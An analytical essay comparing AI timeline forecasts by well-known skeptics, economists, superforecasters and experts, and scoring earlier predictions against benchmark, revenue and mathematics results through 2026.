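Skeptics publicly argue that advanced AI is further off, or will matter less, than forecasters generally expect. Several of the best-known skeptics now give dates that would have sounded radical ten years ago, yet people often treat a forecast as conservative if it matches a well-known skeptic's.

Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, described this change in her essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. She recalls a 2016 post, Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that used 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. The post was about transformative AI. In another note, Open Philanthropy called its view that AI had a reasonable chance of becoming transformative within several decades "very contentious".

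Toner thinks both sides of the old debate were sensible. People with short timelines said that preparing for the technology could take as long as developing it, so work on safety research, security and international agreements should start at once. Their opponents wanted to focus on existing problems such as bias and surveillance. By April 2025, many of those opponents had shortened their estimates to 10 or 20 years. They still disagreed about the date, but they had accepted the premise of the other side's case for preparing.

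A commenter replying to Toner on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that long timelines had become short only among people Toner knew of in technology circles. Two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them, and answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter acknowledged that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought people in technology might equally be underestimating physics.

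The views of one room of physicists are weak evidence, but surveys support a milder version of the objection. In 2023, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor. Toner's description therefore fits people who argue about timelines in public better than it fits AI researchers as a whole.

### Three ways the skeptical position can shift

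When someone says that "even the skeptics" now expect AGI soon, a skeptic may have revised a forecast. Or nobody may have changed their mind, and podcasters and journalists may now be inviting someone who expects AGI sooner to argue the late side. The argument may also have moved from when AI will arrive to what it will change, so that a person can accept an early date and still be a skeptic. Dated statements help to tell these cases apart.

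| Vintage | Skeptic | Event | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rodney Brooks | AGI | 50% chance by 2200 |
| 2022 | Gary Marcus | AGI | Offered to bet against it by the end of 2029 |
| October 2024 | Yann LeCun | Human-level AI | Several years if not a decade, possibly much longer |
| 2025 | Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| July 2025 | Dwarkesh Patel | AGI | 60% chance by 2040 |
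| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy | AGI | About a decade away |
| September 2026 | Ramez Naam | Sudden explosion to superintelligence | Not soon |
| November 2026 | Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| November 2026 | Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

### Patel and Erdil revised their dates

Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, where many of the people in this debate have appeared. In his June 2025 essay on its site, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he called continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, a huge bottleneck. The next month he told the Limitless Podcast that he saw a 60% chance of AGI by 2040.

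Patel changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He writes that earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. He thinks automated research would then bring so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. AI that good would meet most definitions of AGI, so he has revised his forecast rather than switched to an easier milestone. But he doesn't attach a probability to 2030, so it can't be read as a median.

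Patel attributes his new date to three months of debating the question and to AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. He also cites METR's finding that AI research at Anthropic had sped up. The people he thanks for working through much of the research and writing with him include Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, so Patel's new date is not independent of the AI Futures Project's.

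Patel still holds his old objection. A reader who used AI at work every day told him that the essay didn't match their experience. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answered that he had spent a year and a half arguing that missing learning abilities make models less productive. He still thought it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work. His forecast changed because he now expects AI to automate AI research first.

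Erdil's revision is smaller and harder to measure because he has forecast several different events. His median of 2055 to 2060 in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* was for faster US economic growth. A 2025 interview with Patel opens with the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". Forethought gives his median for the full automation of remote work as 2045, then 20 years away.

By November 27, 2026, his median for "full automation" was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). If that phrase covers only remote work, he moved his date five years earlier. If it also covers physical work, the revision is larger, because he gave an earlier date for a harder event. His predicted wait fell from 20 years to about 14, and less than two years of that drop came from the passage of time.

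His median also doesn't show how much short-term risk he saw. In the same debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote a long essay defending a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, Erdil, arguing the skeptical side, gave twice that probability to an event at least as dramatic within about two years. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needed a plan either way.

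### Karpathy and Naam came to fill the role

Karpathy co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving team. His October 2025 interview with Patel was titled "AGI is still a decade away". It sounded like a skeptic's forecast because people around him had come to expect AGI within two or three years. A decade from then is 2035, about two years later than the Metaculus median at the time but 12 years earlier than the survey median for HLMI. It also falls inside the window for which Karnofsky had defended a 10% chance.

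Karpathy's reasons were mostly technical. The newsletter Understanding AI summarizes his criticism of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning and be graded only once, on the whole response, so it learns little about which steps were good. Karpathy expected a major change in training methods to address this, and thought the field would then need "three or four or five more". He also said that AI leaders had promised too much because they needed to raise money. But he called himself "very bullish on technology" and expected the industry to use all the data centers it was building.

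Naam, a futurist and novelist, is an even less typical skeptic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published in September, he accepts that narrow superintelligence already exists and expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology. He disputes only a runaway intelligence explosion. He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

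In a simplified version of the loop, each unit of AI progress lets AI systems contribute *f* further units, each of which contributes *f* more. Total progress is 1 + *f* + *f*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *f*) if *f* is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise. If the loop is five to ten times too weak for that, *f* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI's help multiplies progress by only 1.11 to 1.25.

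Naam also wrote that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration, though he conceded that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next". Less than six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If AI's help caused all of that doubling, *f* would be 0.5, and the loop would need to be only twice as strong for acceleration to run away. More computing power probably explains some of the doubling, and one company's results may not hold for the others, but *f* could also rise as models improve. METR's result doesn't refute Naam, but it makes the upper half of his range hard to defend.

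A forecaster can doubt an explosion and still expect transformative AI early. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* gives Ord's reasons for thinking that automated AI research probably won't cause an explosion. Writing code may not be the bottleneck in research, since someone also has to choose the experiments and invent new designs, and progress could flatten even if AI learned to do all of that. Ord's median date for transformative AI is still 2038. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about the explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" with or without one.

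### Why LeCun, Marcus and Brooks did not move

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. He has consistently argued that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world works or how to remember or plan. He wants to replace them with systems that learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data.

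Yann LeCun thinks language models are a dead end, and an official who heard only that could wrongly infer that he expects a long wait for human-level AI. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the necessary advances would take at least a decade and probably much more. That October he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and pointed out that this did not conflict with Sam Altman's "few thousand days". He added that the distribution had a long tail and that AI almost always takes longer than people expect. So LeCun and Altman, the head of OpenAI, disagreed far more about the method than about the date. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on his alternative, so he too has a commercial interest in the argument.

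Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks are unreliable outside the situations they were trained on and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet against it. One of his proposed tests was whether an AI could work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Someone who offers an even bet against AGI by 2029 thinks the chance is below 50%, but their estimate could be 45% or 1%, and we can't tell from the offer what they expect after 2029.

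His later criticism was more about usefulness than dates. In a 2025 op-ed in *The New York Times*, Marcus urged companies to concentrate on specialized tools and cited a study in which 95% of companies got little or no return from AI pilots. Understanding AI checked the study and found that the 95% figure was for custom enterprise tools. Pilots based on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT succeeded 40% of the time. The study gives little support to his claim that general-purpose models are the problem, although custom business tools are not the kind of scientific system he had in mind.

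Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is the clearest exception to Toner's pattern. For Martin Ford's 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, he gave 2200 as the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. On his blog the same year, he predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, or understand people as a six-year-old does before 2050.

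Brooks has two main reasons. He thinks people see a machine do one thing well and wrongly assume it can do whatever else a person with that skill could do. He also thinks they underestimate how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a product that works everywhere, especially when the product has to move around among people. The second reason applies much more to robots than to software. Patel could be right that AI will match every expert by 2030 even if Brooks is right about the robot dog, unless that AI speeds up robotics research.

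### When the dispute is about effects

Some skeptics give no arrival date because they think it is the wrong question. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that the least productive parts of an economy tend to become a larger share of it over time. Much of US output already comes from inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidizes, and Cowen expects them to adopt AI slowly or use it badly. The more AI improves everything else, the more these sectors will limit overall growth.

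Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the fullest version of this position in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but gradually and under human control. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and adoption, in which people and institutions change how they work. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A hospital, for instance, has to test a diagnostic tool on its own patients however quickly the underlying model was trained. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if methods improve quickly.

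In *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no single capability would have sudden effects when it appeared, and that businesses and governments would not know what to do differently if a company announced AGI tomorrow. It would be a mistake to list them in a table of forecasts with a date such as 2060, because their testable prediction is about how fast AI spreads.

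The skeptics have some historical support. Understanding AI retells the economist Paul David's account of the electric motor, which went on sale in the 1880s but did not become common in factories until the 1920s. Factories had been built around one large shaft connected to a steam engine, and owners had to redesign them before small motors at each workstation paid off.

Recent revenue can be read as a sign of either fast or slow adoption. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year. Few products have grown so fast, yet that equals only about 0.2% of US GDP. If revenue grew another hundredfold within a few years, it would be hard to keep calling adoption slow.

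The comparison with factories is also imperfect, because owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, while an AI that could do everything a remote employee does might fit into a company as easily as a new hire. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent an AI company from automating its own research, which is the event Patel and Kokotajlo are forecasting. Cowen's arguments mostly don't apply to that event, though Naam's and Ord's do.

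### What economists expect from rapid progress

Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30% (Shenk, 2026, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*). Forecasters could be this far apart because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey designed to separate these two explanations.

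Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public completed the survey. It took eight hours on average, and the institute paid the experts $100 an hour. Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030, then forecast the economy overall and under each description.

| Scenario for 2030 | What AI can do | Economists' average probability |
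|---|---|---|
| Slow | Handle half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Handle almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks | 14.0% |

An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents could assume that regulation or habit would delay its use.

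Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the five years to 2050, compared with 2.5% overall. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. The economists attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. US growth last averaged 3.5% over a decade between 1992 and 2001, and participation was below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

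| Group | Growth to 2050, overall | Growth to 2050, rapid scenario | 10th to 90th percentile, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' explanations, summarized by the Forecasting Research Institute, overlap with Cowen's and with those in *AI as Normal Technology*. The economists cited decades of delay with earlier technologies, tasks that still depend on people, an aging population, and shortages of chips and electricity. Several pointed out that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth.

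Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected earlier estimates, such as Goldman Sachs's 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year. Karger and colleagues report his conclusion that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. But in their own survey, more of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do than about how fast AI would improve. Economists who publish a model also choose its assumptions about AI, which may make their disagreements look more technological than they are. A single survey can't show that the argument has changed over time, because nobody asked these people the same questions five years earlier.

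Erdil expects major AI progress to come later than the economists do, but he expects its effects to be enormous. In a 2024 paper, he and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor. The economists think substantial progress by 2030 is likely but expect modest effects. Either view can be described as "conservative", but the two require very different preparations.

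Only about 3% of the experts the institute contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, more often European and less published than those invited, and just two came from the group of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and region, which changed the main results little. But reweighting can't correct for an interest in AI that leads someone to spend eight hours on a questionnaire.

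Schubert has a different reason to doubt such surveys. He gives more weight to observed trends in AI's abilities and revenue. The trend in abilities is a good argument against the 14% that economists gave to rapid progress, especially since they answered before most of 2026's advances. It is a much weaker argument against the 3.5%, because the rapid scenario already assumes AI that surpasses people at most tasks. Revenue is better evidence on that figure, but a few years of one industry's sales can't establish how fast the whole economy will be growing in the late 2040s.

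## Scoring earlier cautious forecasts against events

Nobody can check a growth forecast for 2050 yet, and most median arrival dates for advanced AI are still in the future. But forecasters in surveys and tournaments have also answered questions about test scores, company revenue and particular mathematical problems, and many of those outcomes are now known. They show which forecasters expected too little from AI and which expected too much.

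### Superforecasters against experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, who worked on it with the Forecasting Research Institute, it brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century. A separate group of college graduates answered some of the same questions.

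The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups on the first 38 questions with known outcomes. Four were about AI tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
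| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but the experts had given each result two to four times the probability that the other group had. The four results aren't independent evidence, since better language models raised all the scores. If they were, multiplying the four ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is about 3 to 1.

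On climate technology, the superforecasters' caution helped them. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected more technological progress on all six questions, so they were more accurate when progress was fast and less accurate when it was slow. Over the whole set of questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

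Both groups easily beat the college graduates. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but still not as accurate as extending the trend. Many of the questions suited such rules because they asked about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey of AI researchers, had cited a similar result from politics, where experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

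Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters from the platform Hypermind also underestimated AI test scores by the widest margin in contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran between 2021 and 2023. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a second study in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that record, in numbers, what experts and the public believe about AI. The panel began with more than 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. It is due to run through 2028, so most of its questions are still open. However, AI has already passed some of the levels that panelists forecast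 for later years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks, before the institute had published the results. But the test had only 15 problems, according to a commenter on the post, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The 2026 forecast of 14% corresponds to about two, so it was too low by three problems.

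A question about METR's time horizon shows more clearly where the caution came from. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open. That was already above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts'.

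Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April 20 and the end of December 2026 implies a doubling every 216 days. That is close to the long-run average for METR's better-known 50% measure, which *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts at about 210 days. But it also reports that the doubling time had shortened to about 135 days in 2025. At that rate, 1.5 hours would become about 5.5 by the end of December. The panelists' median matches a return to the old, slower trend, whatever their reasoning.

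### Todd's scores and the arithmetic of percentages

Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he scored his own forecasts and other people's. The table lists the main results he reports.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
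| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that usually take an expert hours or days. Todd was more optimistic about it than most of the panel but still expected far too little progress. The revenue forecast was closer, though still too low, as the two companies passed the predicted level about five months early. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

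He gives two reasons for his low numbers. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misjudged what a small rise in a low score means.

A test usually contains problems of varied difficulty. As models improve steadily, they first solve a few easy problems, then most of the rest in quick succession, and finally the hardest ones, so the score follows an S-shaped curve. The curve is much closer to a straight line if we plot the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing.

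| Change in score | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 2.04 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.111 | 0.250 | 2.25 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.111 | 0.136 | 1.23 |

The first two changes each roughly double the odds, and the third raises them by a little over a fifth. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects the next step to be from 10% to 12% is forecasting a sharp slowdown, probably without meaning to.

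The FrontierMath result looks less strange when expressed in odds. The best score was 2% in mid-December 2024 and about 40% a year later, so the odds rose 33-fold. Another year at that rate would have taken the score to 96%, and it reached 94% in nine months.

But about a week after that mid-December score, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored 24%. Measured from o3's score, the odds only doubled during 2025, and another doubling would give just 58% at the end of 2026. Using odds keeps a forecaster from mistaking a low score for slow progress, but the forecaster still has to choose which past period to extrapolate from.

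### When AI would solve a famous open problem

The largest miss in Todd's review concerns research mathematics. AI Impacts had asked about this in its 2023 survey, as one of 39 specific tasks. Researchers gave all but four of them at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists the four they thought would take longest:

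| Task | Median wait from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Working out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 years |
| Installing the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 years |
| Proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 22 years |
| Solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 years |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. A 27-year wait from 2023 would end in 2050. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the next survey, held in December 2024. Todd gives its median for this task as about 2054, a few years later than the previous date.

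Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 21 months after that survey, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Researchers had expected a wait of almost 30 years. They also seem to have misjudged the order of the tasks, since the 2023 respondents expected a machine to be able to wire a house ten years before it could solve such a problem.

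Todd's forecast measures the surprise better than the survey median does, because he gave a probability for a date close to the event. He put the chance at 7% by December 2027. In 2025, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a median probability of 60% by 2040 for an easier version in which AI helps substantially. That forecast looks much less wrong than 2054, but its deadline was so late that it would have done little to prepare anyone for 2026.

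Todd could name only a few people who had predicted it. One was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose July 2025 forecast Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that organizations rely on forecasts that "consistently underestimate near-term progress". That is too sweeping. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked people to predict several AI measures for the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Their results appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

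| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

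These forecasters predicted test results well, overestimated public concern and badly underestimated revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure was probably about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the higher figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

Luck also contributed to the near-perfect FrontierMath forecast. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the median forecast before the announcement was below 24%, so AI had passed the level predicted for the end of 2025 before that year began. Later responses raised the median to 40%.

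Ajeya Cotra finished third in this survey. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were slightly too high for almost every test and far too low for revenue. This is the opposite of what people would expect if they held the common belief that AI improves quickly on tests but slowly in usefulness.

Kokotajlo and Lifland made more aggressive predictions in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, and graded the first batch the following February. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the pace of real-world progress on each measure with the pace in the scenario. Overall, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they added a note saying that newer data put the figure at about 75%.

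Progress relative to AI 2027's predictions varied a lot between measures. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. For coding time horizons, the result depends on which prediction we use. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of the forecast model's central path, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

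The result also depends on the averaging method. They averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. A plain average over all the individual predictions gives 75%, although they consider that a worse guide.

The scenario describes a takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, that lasts from the start to the end of 2027, or from 1.75 to 2.75 years after publication. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing by 0.65 stretches those intervals to 2.7 and 4.2 years, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the true dates would be later than this calculation gives, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Their adjusted range at the 65% pace was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

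That events have fallen behind *AI 2027* is a weak criticism of its authors' forecasts, since most of them had medians later than 2027 when they published it. The grade was also soon out of date. Less than two months after giving it, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to speeding up research, one of the measures running behind in February, was five months ahead of the scenario.

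### Predictions that came too early

The best-known failed AI forecasts were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had built some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years after that prediction. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do". Two years later Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

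In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years after they were made. The wait tended to be similar across decades, which suggests that many people were choosing a comfortable distance instead of calculating one. The study also reported that experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, but Katja Grace later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

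The famous quotations may also give a misleading picture of their time, since the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 survey were much less optimistic.

So far, forecasts of human-level AI could only be proven wrong by being too early. Simon's date of 1985 passed without such a machine, so he was wrong. A forecast of 2100 can't be shown to be too late until the machine exists. Any list of failed AGI forecasts compiled before AGI arrives will therefore contain only forecasts that were too early, even if just as many were too late.

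Recent predictions by technology leaders provide a fresher test. By August 2026 AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the 12 prominent forecasts it tracks and counted four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
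- Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Only one of the five predictions came true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That is a poor record, but counting hits and misses treats a prediction that comes true a month late the same as one that never does. Todd measured how late company leaders' predictions were and found that the leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. He found that readers would have done well to expect anything promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

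Independent researchers have also expected too much. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that by August 2025 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks half the time. Progress that year was roughly 50% faster than the historical rate, but the very large jump he had considered possible did not happen.

The cautious forecasters have one clear success. Most people expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd confirms that no large effect has appeared. But he had predicted the same thing while arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Because people who expected AGI early and people who expected it late agreed on this question, the result does little to show whose forecasts for the 2030s to believe.

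### From a missed test score to a long-range date

If a group underestimated test scores, an analyst may want to move its long-range dates earlier by a similar proportion. Suppose AI is progressing twice as fast as researchers assumed in 2022, when their median forecast for HLMI was 2060, 38 years away.

| How much of the 38-year wait depends on the faster progress | Corrected median |
|---|---|
| All of it | 2041 |
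| Half of it | About 2050 |
| None of it | 2060 |

The test scores show, at most, that progress on tests was faster than expected. They don't establish which row is right. HLMI includes physical work, so someone who thinks robots will take decades has reason to choose the second row or even the third.

Some direct evidence so far suggests that accurate short-range forecasters don't share a view of the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. However, beliefs about catastrophe depend on much more than arrival dates. The AI Digest survey is more relevant because it asked when people expected HLMI. Those who expected it by 2030 predicted higher test scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with the later group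 ahead by a margin small enough to be chance. Since 90% of all respondents expected HLMI by 2040, the survey compares early dates with fairly early ones and is of little use for judging a forecast of 2070.

Two people can also agree about the tests and disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI will take several more decades. They disagree partly about how much a high score reveals about progress toward HLMI, so a run of high scores would not settle the matter.

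The mathematics result is stronger evidence because it contradicts a particular reason for expecting a long wait. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight, and other forecasters may have relied on the same idea. Anyone who predicted a late date because of that gap in mathematics now needs a different argument, but the result does much less to weaken late forecasts based on robotics or slow adoption.

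The tournament will provide a longer-range check in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

### Who chose the questions

Which forecasters look more accurate can depend on which questions are scored. In the 2022 tournament, the experts scored well ahead on the AI tests, but the superforecasters scored best on the questions about hydrogen and carbon capture.

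Most scored questions about AI concern benchmarks, because they produce a number on a known date. Researchers tend to publish a benchmark when current models do badly on it, and companies then work to raise their scores. A forecaster who expects little change will therefore lose on these questions more often than on questions about hospitals or courts, which surveys ask less often. Researchers at AI Digest and the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), and about half of that survey covered tests related to AI research. That focus is sensible for checking the view that automated research will drive everything else, but it gave forecasters who think tests are a poor guide to AI's usefulness much less chance to be proved right.

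Scoring forecasts of when something will happen can introduce another bias. People notice when AI does a task that researchers expected in 2054, but they may not notice when a task expected by 2026 hasn't happened. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* pointed out that many of its milestones were predicted to occur within the following decade, and so would test the experts' forecasts. That decade is over. A fair score would count every milestone whose predicted date has passed, along with those that arrived early.

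Graders also have to decide what a prediction meant. Hinton said that AI would do better than radiologists. The ledger marked him wrong because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, which tests whether AI had displaced them. That test is reasonable because he also advised people to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't settle whether AI reads scans better. The ledger also counts Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, while Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading themselves as Todd was, rated their statement that AI would "function more like employees" that year as fairly accurate.

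The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel will rely on its own panelists to score one of its most important forecasts. It describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and in December of that year the panelists will choose the description that fits best. Experts predicted on average that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert could be 90% sure that rapid progress won't happen and still expect a quarter of the panel to say that it did.

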